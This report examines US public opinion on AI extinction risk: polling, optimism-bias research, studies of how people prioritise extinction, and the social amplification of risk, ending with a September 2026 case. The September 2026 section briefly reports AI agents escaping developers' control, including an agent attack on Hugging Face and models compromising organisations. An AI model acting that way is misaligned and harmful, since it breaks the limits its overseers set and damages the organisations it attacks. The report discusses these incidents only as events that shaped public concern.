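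Using AI may well make people more positive about it. A nurse who saves an hour a day on paperwork has a good reason to expect benefits. But people who already expect benefits are more likely to start using AI than people who distrust it, so users would be more positive than non-users even if using AI changed nobody's mind.

The result about knowledge has problems too. YouGov asked people how much they knew about AI but did not test them. People who claim to know a great deal about most subjects may also tend to choose the strongest answer to questions about concern. Young adults were twice as concerned about AI extinction as people over 65 in 2023, so age would explain part of the gap if young adults are also more likely to say that they know a lot about AI. The group that claimed the most knowledge was probably small. If it was a tenth of the 1,110 respondents, its figure of 49% has a margin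 of error of at least 9 points.

Another, more direct explanation is that people who follow AI closely have heard more of the arguments that it could cause extinction. If so, knowledge of AI could raise fear of extinction while using it improves people's opinion of the technology.

Other studies of knowledge have had conflicting results. In the German survey, people who rated themselves as more competent with AI saw slightly less risk in it, but self-rated competence explained only 3% of the differences in perceived risk. Brauner and colleagues cite research by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk in AI. In the Clearer Thinking study, knowledge made no notable difference. All three studies concern AI's risks in general, which people seem to judge differently from extinction. For example, older Germans saw more risk in AI than younger ones did, but in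 the United States younger people were more afraid of extinction.

Pollsters could check whether people overstate their knowledge of AI by asking how much they know about several AI products, including one that doesn't exist. To find out whether using AI changes people's minds about extinction, researchers would need to give a random half of a group of non-users access to an AI system and ask everyone about extinction before and after. For now, national trends give little reason to expect familiarity to calm the public, since concern in Pew's surveys did not fall between 2023 and 2026 as AI spread into many more homes and workplaces.

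## Why do people who think extinction is likely rarely treat it as urgent?

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered US voters, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The Argument reports that 25% of voters called extinction likely without naming AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. AI was therefore a top issue for about 7% of the voters who thought extinction was likely (2 ÷ 27) and about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Because of rounding, the first figure could be anywhere from 4% to 11%.

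Other polls from 2026 also put AI low on voters' lists. In June, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in their own words. The economy came first with 32%, Iran had 10% and climate had 1%. AI had no category of its own. In October, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led the list in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). Living costs were also well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey covered in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

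Yet voters readily support action on AI. The AI Policy Institute, which has policy aims of its own, found in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Respondents can support an off switch without giving anything up, but to name AI as a top issue they have to leave out another one.

### Do people think they will escape?

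Optimism bias is an obvious possible explanation. People who expect bad things to happen mainly to others could accept that a danger is real and still feel safe. The psychologist Neil Weinstein introduced the usual test in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Comparative optimism means rating one's own chance of harm below that of similar people.

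In later studies, people usually rate their own chance of experiencing an event on a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). Any one person may well be safer than average, but a whole population can't be, so the answers should average zero. For bad events, the average is usually below zero.

Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, argue that people with no bias at all could produce the same result. They imagine a group who know their own futures. About 6% of people in Britain get lung cancer. The 6% who know they will get it circle +3, the top of the scale. The other 94% know that they won't, so their risk is a little below the average of 6%, and they circle −1. The group's average is then:

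0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A researcher would call this group optimistic, although every answer is correct. To balance the others, the future patients would have to circle about +16. Small samples make the problem worse because they are more likely to include too few future patients than too many. If a sample of 100 includes five future patients instead of six, the average falls to −0.80. A third problem arises when people overestimate how common a rare disease is. Most people have no warning signs, so they reasonably rate their own risk below the inflated average, and too few people have warning signs to balance their answers.

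Rare good events can help distinguish the two accounts. Optimists should think such events are more likely to happen to them than to others. The statistical account predicts apparent pessimism, because most people will miss out and have some reason to expect it. Harris and colleagues found this apparent pessimism. After they controlled for how common each event was, its desirability no longer predicted people's answers. In four more studies, they asked about outcomes that would affect either the participant or someone else, first in fictional scenarios and then with £5 at stake. Participants never rated a bad outcome as less likely for themselves than for someone else.

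Shepperd and colleagues, who include Weinstein, doubt that these statistical problems matter much in practice. They also note that the criticism applies only to studies that ask people to compare themselves with others. Harris and colleagues accept the second point but reply that most research on optimism uses this method. Their own tests also have a weakness, because losing £5 is much less serious than having a heart attack, and people may need optimism only when a danger frightens them.

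### Good news and bad news

In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked 19 people to estimate their chances of each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, the researchers told them how often the misfortune happens to similar people, and later asked for a second estimate. For example, someone who had put their risk of cancer at 40% might lower it to 31% after learning that the average was 30%, while someone who had started at 10% might raise it only to 14%. Fifteen of the 19 participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, although the group remembered both kinds of news equally well.

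Shah, Harris and others argue in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that this result is another statistical artefact. They found no optimistic updating in five experiments. Garrett and Sharot illustrate one part of the objection in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017). Suppose a man puts his own chance of being robbed at 10% and the average person's at 40%, then learns that the average is 30%. Under the original method, this counts as bad news because 30% is higher than his own 10%, so leaving his estimate unchanged counts as optimism. But he has learned that robbery is rarer than he thought, so he has no reason to raise his estimate.

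Garrett and Sharot reply that such cases are uncommon and that the bias remains when researchers classify the news correctly. They also criticise Shah and colleagues' test of pleasant events, in which people seemed to learn more from bad news than from good. They say Shah's team made up the statistics for events such as eating at a favourite restaurant. Most events also had low probabilities, which left more room to lower an estimate than to raise it. Garrett and Sharot measured how often everyday events happen in a month, used those figures instead, and found optimistic updating for both pleasant and unpleasant events.

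*Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* reports that people resist bad news even when compared with an ideal reasoner. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* questions much of the evidence for optimism and finds that people generally change their minds too little. Burton and colleagues reported uneven updating about neutral events, where optimism can't be the cause, but Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, found no uneven updating among 100 people. There is reasonable evidence that people take in good news about themselves more readily, though critics still dispute it. The evidence from the −3 to +3 scale is weaker.

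### Nobody can be safer than average from extinction

Comparative optimism can persist even when a danger is widespread. In *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias*, people rated their own risk of catching COVID-19 below that of their peers. But any one person could hope to avoid the virus, whereas nobody can sensibly expect to be the sole survivor of extinction. The only way to escape extinction is to die of something else first, so an 80-year-old can rationally rate her own risk below her granddaughter's.

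People could still be too optimistic about humanity as a whole, perhaps because they expect somebody to solve the problem in time. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* defines absolute optimism as an estimate that is rosier than an objective standard. Researchers can't show that people have this kind of optimism about AI extinction, because there is no objective standard to compare their estimates with.

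People may take in good news about humanity more readily than bad, but the evidence from other hazards is mixed. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) asked 32 people about their own risks and the average person's. They found this bias when people judged their own risks, but for the average person's risks it disappeared after they accounted for factors such as how often each participant had received good news. However, *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* reports biased updating about a danger that everyone shares, and links it to less environmentally friendly behaviour later. To test for the bias with AI, experimenters could tell people that the median AI researcher gives a 5% chance of extinction, then check whether those who had said 9% lower their estimates by more than those who had said 1% raise theirs.

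Even if that experiment found a bias, it would not explain why people who think extinction is likely rarely treat it as urgent. Optimism about humanity lowers people's estimates of how likely extinction is, but the 27% in The Argument's poll had already called it likely.

Optimism about timing is a more plausible explanation for the gap. The Argument's question, as reported, has no deadline, so a voter could call extinction likely while thinking of the year 2500. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites two older studies in which most people who expected humanity to die out thought it would take at least 500 years. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because people still rank extinction below other problems when researchers ask specifically about the next 100 years.

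### The contrast with jobs

Job loss differs from extinction because some workers can hope to keep their jobs. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21%. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, said that people seem more willing to predict a tougher market than to picture themselves losing out in it.

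That 40-point gap does not necessarily show comparative optimism. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone could correctly expect fewer jobs while nine workers in ten correctly expected to keep theirs. The gap also partly reflects the wording, since Quinnipiac asked what people expected in one question and how concerned they were in the other. And people do not always play down harm to themselves and those they know. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of people aged 18 to 34 said that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, although research suggests that such losses are rarer.

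Similar arithmetic can't reconcile a high chance of extinction with a low chance of dying in it. Any chance Dana gives to AI killing everyone within her lifetime is also a chance of AI killing her, so if she stays calm, it can't be because she expects to survive when others don't.

### How likely extinction would have to be

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies on why people don't give extinction a higher priority. All five were about extinction from any cause, not just AI.

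| Study | Date | Participants | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | July 2022 | 185 Americans | Say how likely extinction is, and how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority |
| 1b | February 2023 | 143 Chinese | The same two estimates |
| 2 | March 2024 | 251 Americans | Rank preventing extinction against seven other issues |
| 3 | January 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Set priorities, half of them after thinking about the death of a whole city |
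| 4 | March 2023 | 568 Americans | Set priorities, half of them after a short course on weighing risks |

The median American in the first study estimated a 5% probability of extinction within 100 years. The median Chinese participant estimated 15% for this century, but the difference between the two samples could be due to chance. The median American said extinction would have to be 30% likely to become the very highest priority, and the median Chinese answer was 40%. Of the participants, 71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese set this threshold above their own estimate of the probability. This seems to explain the lack of urgency, because people can think extinction is quite possible but not likely enough to come first.

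A bar of 30% is very high if people judge risks by expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it is. For example, a 5% chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. This alone doesn't make extinction the top priority, because people also have to consider how far society can reduce the risk. Some theories of rational choice also give less weight to gambles than expected value does.

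In the January 2023 experiment, Coleman and colleagues tried to make the scale of extinction easier to grasp. They asked half the participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to become the top priority. They then asked all participants the same question about all of humanity. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%.

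Thinking about the city had no detectable effect on priorities, though. Participants weighed preventing extinction against five current issues, including healthcare and education, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 for those who hadn't thought about the city and 0.64 for those who had.

In March 2023, half the participants took a 10–15 minute course on expected value, which taught that even an unlikely disaster can deserve priority if enough is at stake. Of those who took it, 85% solved at least two of three practice problems. The course barely changed the median bar, which was 22% without it and 20% with it. Average priorities were also almost identical, at −0.68 and −0.69.

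The course lowered people's median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%. This made them less likely to think extinction met their own bar, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. One possible reason is anchoring, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, because participants had just practised with unlikely events such as a volcanic eruption.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, however likely they think extinction is. The city experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an effect of the expected size could easily have gone undetected. The share of people whose bar was above their estimate fell from 75% to 63%, so only about 12% of participants gained a reason to put extinction first. If each of them had moved a full point towards preventing extinction, the average would have risen by 0.12.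 The actual rise was 0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.18.

Priorities also differed between the two experiments. Participants who received no intervention leaned towards preventing extinction in January (+0.54) but towards current issues in March (−0.68). The January participants had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, which is a more plausible reason for the difference than such a large change in opinion within two months. If that is the reason, people's priorities depend heavily on what they have just been thinking about.

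### How bad people think extinction would be

People might also give extinction a low priority because they don't think it is much worse than other catastrophes. In Coleman and colleagues' three surveys, between 66% and 70% of participants called extinction bad, and most of the others called it neither good nor bad. Schubert and colleagues had earlier found that 78% of 183 Americans considered it bad, and then used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to test whether people think it is uniquely bad.

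Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people which difference in badness was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, since survivors could rebuild civilisation but extinction would destroy humanity's whole future. The table shows the share who agreed with him in several versions of the question.

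| Version of the question | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a wonderful future unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% |

Unless prompted, most people seem to think mainly about the victims. More of them consider the loss of the species when the victims are zebras. More British participants also considered it when the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, but in the American sample that difference could be due to chance. Among people who had made existential risk their main cause, 24 of 28 agreed with Parfit without any prompt.

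The reminder roughly doubled agreement, which suggests that many people had overlooked the long-term future. But it also hinted at the answer the researchers had in mind. Even with the reminder, half the British participants and most of the Americans disagreed with Parfit. The first catastrophe kills four times as many people as the second would add to the toll, so someone who cares about people alive today, but not about people who may never exist, can disagree with him after careful thought without making a mistake.

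That view explains why people might not see extinction as uniquely bad, but not why they would rank it below ordinary problems. The death of all 8 billion people alive today would still be far worse than anything else on a voter's list of concerns.

### Numbers, worry and helplessness

One explanation is what psychologists call psychic numbing, the loss of feeling as numbers grow. A million deaths do not feel a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths. This would make people's bars fall much too little as the number of victims rises, which is what happened in the city experiment. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. If priority followed expected deaths, even someone who would put the city first only if its destruction were certain should put humanity first at a 1 in 8,000 chance of extinction, or 0.0125%. The median bar for humanity after people had thought about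 the city was 9.5%, 760 times as high.

People may also have a limited capacity for worry. If so, hearing about extinction should make them worry less about other harms from AI, but Hoes and Gilardi found no sign of this in their experiments. A war or a rise in prices should also make people worry less about extinction. Priority polls can't test this because they limit how many issues people can name. A voter with a dozen serious worries can still choose only two top issues in The Argument's poll. A better test would follow the same people through an economic shock and measure their worry about each issue separately.

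People could also reasonably give extinction a low priority if they thought nobody could prevent it, but most participants in Coleman and colleagues' studies thought the risk could be reduced. In the first study, 92% of the Americans surveyed thought humanity could reduce it at least slightly, and in a later study 67% agreed that society could reduce it meaningfully. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the ability of governments to help at 5.8 and that of typical citizens at 3.0. Feeling powerless as an individual could explain why Dana does nothing about AI herself, but not why she leaves it off her list of problems for the government. However, these answers concerned extinction from any cause, and people may be more fatalistic about AI. Axios describes such fatalism among young adults.

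Many people may think that society should first help those who are suffering now. In March 2024 Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. That ranking fits a preference for present needs, except that car crashes, which kill people every day, came last.

Participants also disagreed sharply about where to rank extinction. The standard deviation of their ranks was 2.7, larger than the 2.3 that random ranking would produce. That can happen only if many people put extinction near the top and many others put it near the bottom, so "sixth of eight" poorly describes what most participants thought.

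### Bias or different values

A person who puts poverty above extinction may care more about people who are suffering now, or prefer a sure benefit to a small reduction in the risk of a disaster that may never happen, so her ranking doesn't show that she is biased. Researchers who say she should give more weight to future generations are disagreeing with her values.

To show bias without assuming the right values, researchers must find answers that conflict with a person's own standards. If Dana thinks extinction has a 30% chance and leaves it off her list, she is inconsistent if her threshold for putting it first is 20%, but not if it is 50%. About a quarter of the people who received no intervention in the city experiment gave an estimate at or above their own threshold. Coleman and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could check whether those people also favoured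 preventing extinction over current issues. If they did not, different values would be a poor explanation for their choice.

### Answers that were never firm beliefs

In the July 2022 survey, 63% of the Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Yet 71% said the risk would have to be higher than their own estimate to deserve that priority. At least 34% (63 + 71 − 100) therefore gave conflicting answers. Agreement bias probably explains some of this.

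Contradictions like this are easy to explain if many people answer questions about extinction without holding firm beliefs about it. Their answers should then also shift with small changes to the survey and have little connection with what they want done. This fits the fall in estimates after a short course on expected value. It also fits The Argument's poll, in which voters who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than others to make it a top issue.

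The best-supported explanation considered here is that many people will call extinction likely when a pollster asks, especially if the wording makes that answer easy, but may not believe it in the way they believe everyday facts. Psychic numbing and a preference for helping people now probably explain much of the rest, because they give even people with firm views a reason not to treat extinction as urgent. There is little evidence that people have a limited capacity for worry, and most people reject the idea that nothing can be done.

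Loosely held opinions can change quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical until voters see AI affect their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. In the same AI poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which The Argument describes as the two most exposed to AI. His comparison fits jobs better than extinction, because voters can change their priorities after they see a factory replace its workers. With extinction, smaller accidents or warnings that people believe would have to change their priorities beforehand.

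## How do events and news coverage raise or lower the alarm?

Most people will never see an AI accident themselves. They hear about accidents and warnings from journalists, politicians, colleagues and friends, who each decide what to repeat. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) offered a framework for studying how this changes the public's view of a danger. They wanted to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes alarm the public and damage whole industries, while deadlier ones attract little interest.

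### From an event to a public reaction

The process starts with what Kasperson and colleagues call a risk event, which may be an accident or just a report of a newly discovered danger. Few people get the original facts. Most get versions passed on by scientists, regulators, news organisations, campaign groups and friends. In the framework, these people and institutions are amplification stations, named by analogy with a stereo receiver that turns a signal up or down. They can also drop parts of the message and add new ones.

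Suppose a factory emits a certain amount of a pollutant each day. A reporter may add an inference (people could fall ill), a judgement (the amount is over the legal limit) and a symbol (the factory belongs to "big business"). Kasperson and colleagues think adding or removing symbols may be the most powerful way to change a message.

Kasperson and colleagues expect heavy coverage to raise alarm even when every story is accurate, because it keeps one danger in view and reminds people of earlier failures. Public disputes between experts make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. People easily remember dramatic details, such as the report during the Three Mile Island accident that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days. As evidence that coverage matters, Kasperson and colleagues cite research linking people's estimates of the main causes of death to how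 much coverage each cause received. That link doesn't prove that coverage shaped the estimates, since dramatic deaths may attract journalists and be easy to remember for the same reasons.

The audience then changes the message again. People notice only part of what reaches them, interpret it with mental shortcuts, compare it with their values and discuss it with people they know. They may decide to put up with the risk or act against it. If Dana tells the other drivers at the depot what she has read, she also becomes a station.

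Public reactions can in turn affect laws, markets and trust. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, whoever had made it. Reactions can even increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, which are the riskiest phases of running a reactor. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, calls these consequences ripple effects and notes that they may spread far beyond the initial event.

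### How a danger comes to seem smaller

The same people and institutions can also make a danger seem smaller, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples from the 1980s include radon gas in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt, all well-documented hazards that drew relatively little public interest. This can happen even when nobody hides the evidence. With radon, there is no explosion for reporters to film, and people who have lived in a house for years without obvious harm have little reason to mention the gas to their neighbours.

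People also need to play down some risks (attenuation), because they face too many in a day to worry about all of them. This becomes a problem when they ignore a serious danger and fail to protect themselves.

An institution can raise alarm about one source of a risk while lowering it about another. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the fumigant ethylene dibromide while the public was worried about chemicals in food and groundwater. The agency focused on food and water, although it knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical through the air. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about the cancer risks from food and water but not from the air.

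Experiments suggest that reassurance can travel faster than warnings. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* describes a game in which players sent each other "safe" or "danger" signals while a simulated disaster might be coming. Even when a disaster was coming and one player could spread an accurate alert, players were more likely to send safe signals, and false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. Whether a signal was true did not affect how fast it spread, so players weren't favouring falsehoods.

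*Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* reports that when disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round of a game, but warnings spread further in later rounds. Presumably players had learned what could happen if they ignored a warning. People can't learn from experiencing extinction, though they could learn from smaller AI accidents.

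### Messages passed from person to person

Kasperson and colleagues described how messages change but did not measure the changes. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) measured them in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, using an experiment that resembled the game of telephone. In each of 15 chains, the first person spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed, then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people.

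Most of the facts soon disappeared. In one typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information. Only three reached the end, all of them distorted, along with two that had been added in later conversations. The chains also diverged; one came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. Moussaïd and colleagues fitted the number of statements remaining at position x in the chain with the curve x^(−e), where e was 0.96 for positive statements and 0.62 for negative ones. At the tenth position, the curves give:

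- positive statements: 10^(−0.96) ≈ 0.11, or 11% of the original number
- negative statements: 10^(−0.62) ≈ 0.24, or 24% of the original number

A chain that began with equal numbers of each would therefore end with about 69% negative statements (0.24 ÷ 0.35).

It is less clear that the listeners became more afraid. Participants rated danger before and after their conversations, on a scale that the researchers treated as running from 0 to 1. The fitted line for the change in a person's rating was:

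change = 0.45 × (negative share of the message − starting rating) − 0.14

The more negative the message, the higher the final rating. But a person with the average starting rating of 0.65 would end up less worried unless about 96% of the statements they heard were negative (0.65 + 0.14 ÷ 0.45). One likely reason is that participants didn't know enough about triclosan to rate it at the start, so they rated chemicals in food and cosmetics in general, which may have seemed more dangerous. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people pass on than of how frightened they become.

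Participants also adjusted the message to fit their own views, although the correlation was only 0.25. In computer simulations based on these results, a message passed on 50 times usually became either strongly alarming or strongly reassuring, depending largely on the group's initial beliefs. Passing a message on can therefore raise alarm in a worried group and lower it in a relaxed one.

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested whether a dreaded hazard is more prone to amplification. They had 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, pass written messages along 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. The first person in each chain read articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Each chain split into two branches at the sixth position. The sixth person in one branch read only the fifth person's message, while the sixth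 person in the other also read the original articles.

Overall, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about food additives. Participants' perceived risk rose by an average of 13 points out of 100, with no detectable difference between the topics. Jagiello and Hills conclude that negativity increased faster for nuclear energy, but their direct test of that difference was far from significant (p = 0.62). The nuclear messages may have been more negative because participants had already heard more bad things about nuclear power.

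Reading the original articles made the sixth person's message more accurate, with a distortion rate of 20% compared with 61% in the other branch. It did not make the messages significantly less negative, which seems discouraging for anyone who hopes to calm people with balanced information. For nuclear energy, however, that comparison used only seven messages in each branch, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

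*Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, whose participants read the same triclosan articles and wrote messages for others, reports that stress made the messages less alarming, although it might be expected to make them more so.

None of these experiments involved AI, and a chain of ten people is a poor model of a viral post that millions of people read in its original words. The experiments are more relevant to what happens afterwards, when readers describe the post to others.

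### Spring 2023

The pause letter of 22 March 2023 and the extinction statement of 30 May had features that should amplify public alarm. Prominent scientists and company heads signed them, other experts disagreed in public, and the extinction statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which people already associate with mass death.

The polls can't show how much alarm the two documents caused, because YouGov's extinction series began only after the letter, and the spread of ChatGPT could explain much of the rise in Pew's broader measure.

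Most of the fall in concern about extinction came after November 2023, which is hard to explain if fear closely follows the headlines. Coverage may have stayed heavy until the British government's AI Safety Summit that month, or fear may fade slowly as people go longer without a reminder. Concern had risen again by June 2025, a year before the events of summer 2026, so it can rise without an episode on that scale.

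Researchers could test these explanations by comparing monthly counts of news stories or online searches about AI extinction with a monthly poll. YouGov's extinction series has results from only two months of 2023, which is too few for such a comparison.

### September 2026

By late summer 2026, the public had heard about several incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) mentions an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and incidents in which Anthropic's models compromised at least three organisations. Events like these can have high signal value even if they do little direct damage.

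Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September (TechSpot, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction*). He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026) also reported the exchange in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

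The table lists the events around it. Newton is the source for the February resignation and the Senate investigation. Most of the rest comes from a SmarterArticles blog post, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Another safety researcher leaves Anthropic, causing a minor stir |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
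| 8 September | Coxon resigns and Hubinger backs him |
| 10 September | Axios reports that Senator Josh Hawley has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack |
| 11 September | President Trump says he has no concerns about extinction |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower gains in AI capabilities |
| 13–15 September | Public First interviews 2,064 Americans for Politico |
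| 18 September | CBS News publishes a poll on whether AI will harm people |

The resignation didn't prompt the bill, which its sponsors had announced five days earlier. Hawley's investigation concerned the Hugging Face attack, so he might have opened it without the resignation. Amodei's essay is a more plausible effect, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported its direction, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the resignation prompted the essay.

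Journalists described Coxon in ways that could raise or lower his authority. Newton quoted Coxon as saying that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, introduced him as a 27-year-old who had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and put "AI researcher" in quotation marks. Both accounts of his career can be accurate, but someone who read only Newton's would have a different idea of how seriously to take him than someone who read only Bode's.

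Hubinger's reply also lost parts as others passed it on. He had agreed with Coxon, given his own estimate, said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and written that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. CBS News' headline kept the estimate but not the ten-year period. The summary above Stanciuc's article kept his agreement and the lack of a plan, but not what the plan was for. Neither included his belief that Anthropic was trying its best, which was the most reassuring part of the reply. This resembles what happened in the triclosan chains, although two short texts are very little evidence, and the full articles could supply what was left out.

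Attention spread quickly. On 9 September, Axios reported that Coxon's post had more than 110 million views, and a day later Newton gave a figure of 159 million, plus 41 million for Hubinger's reply. These counts are a crude measure because they don't show how many people read the post or believed it. People evidently talked about it offline too, since Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described worries boiling over "inside the office and around the dinner table".

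### Why this warning spread when earlier ones had not

The content of Hubinger's warning was not especially new. Newton notes that Hubinger had been giving similar warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, nearly half the AI researchers had put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, though their estimates were not limited to the next ten years.

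Newton thinks circumstances had changed. Anthropic was by then worth $965 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public, its models had caused real incidents, and public opinion had turned against AI. Under the framework, the resignation itself is another reason. Kasperson and colleagues list officials resigning "in conscience" among events with potentially high signal value, because people may conclude that managers are hiding the risk and can't be trusted.

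The researcher who left in February was also distressed about the pace of progress and Anthropic's part in it, but few people noticed, so a resignation on grounds of conscience is evidently not enough to attract attention. The agent incidents came between the two resignations and may have made the second more believable. A senior colleague who still worked at the company also supported Coxon immediately, which made it harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee. Two resignations are too few to show which difference mattered most.

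### Polls taken after the event

The blog SmarterArticles claims that Americans' belief in the danger "rose on cue" in September, citing the Politico poll. That poll can't show a rise, because Public First did all its interviews after the resignation. The blog also cites the Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025, which asked a different question.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on 18 September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This describes opinion after ten days of intense coverage, but without an earlier poll that used the same questions, it can't show how much the coverage changed people's views.

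YouGov's repeated extinction question is better evidence that concern rose, but the agent incidents and the warnings both came during the long gap before its September result. The polling therefore can't establish whether concern rose before or after Coxon resigned.

Researchers can sometimes isolate the effect of a sudden event if it happens in the middle of a survey. They compare people who answered shortly before it with those who answered shortly after. This works best if the pollster invited people in random order, since those who reply late often differ from those who reply early. It also needs a large sample. If about half the public is concerned, a study needs roughly 1,570 people on each side of the event to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5 points:

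n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (2.8 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,570

The 2.8 is the number of standard errors needed for that chance of success at the usual 95% confidence level. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people would miss many changes of this size. Researchers would also have to interview the same people again weeks later to see whether the alarm lasted.

### What lowers the alarm

Competing news is probably the most common reason that alarm fades. Kasperson and colleagues point out that repeated stories draw attention to one danger and away from others, so a war or an election can push AI out of view. People who stop hearing about AI don't necessarily change their minds about it, so competing news should reduce how many people mention AI unprompted more than how many call extinction likely when a pollster asks.

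Using AI every day without disaster may also reassure people. Kasperson and colleagues give driving as an example of a risky activity that comes to feel safe with experience. But many people evidently find chatbots helpful and still think AI could destroy humanity. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, as SmarterArticles reports, while 53% of all respondents thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity.

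Experts and commentators can lower alarm by dismissing the fear as hype. In the week of the resignation, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Guardian that *Terminator* scenarios distract from real issues. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the story of human extinction. Bode complains that the press is neglecting a deadlier problem, the collapse of the regulators meant to protect the public. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, accepts that anxiety about AI is rational but calls the ten days of debate absurd and irresponsible.

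A reader persuaded by Ball might fear extinction less and distrust AI companies more, so a poll about AI in general could miss the drop in fear. Kasperson and colleagues expect disagreement among experts to increase concern if people already fear the hazard, because it suggests that nobody understands the danger. Critics of the September warnings may therefore have calmed some readers while helping to keep the subject in the news.

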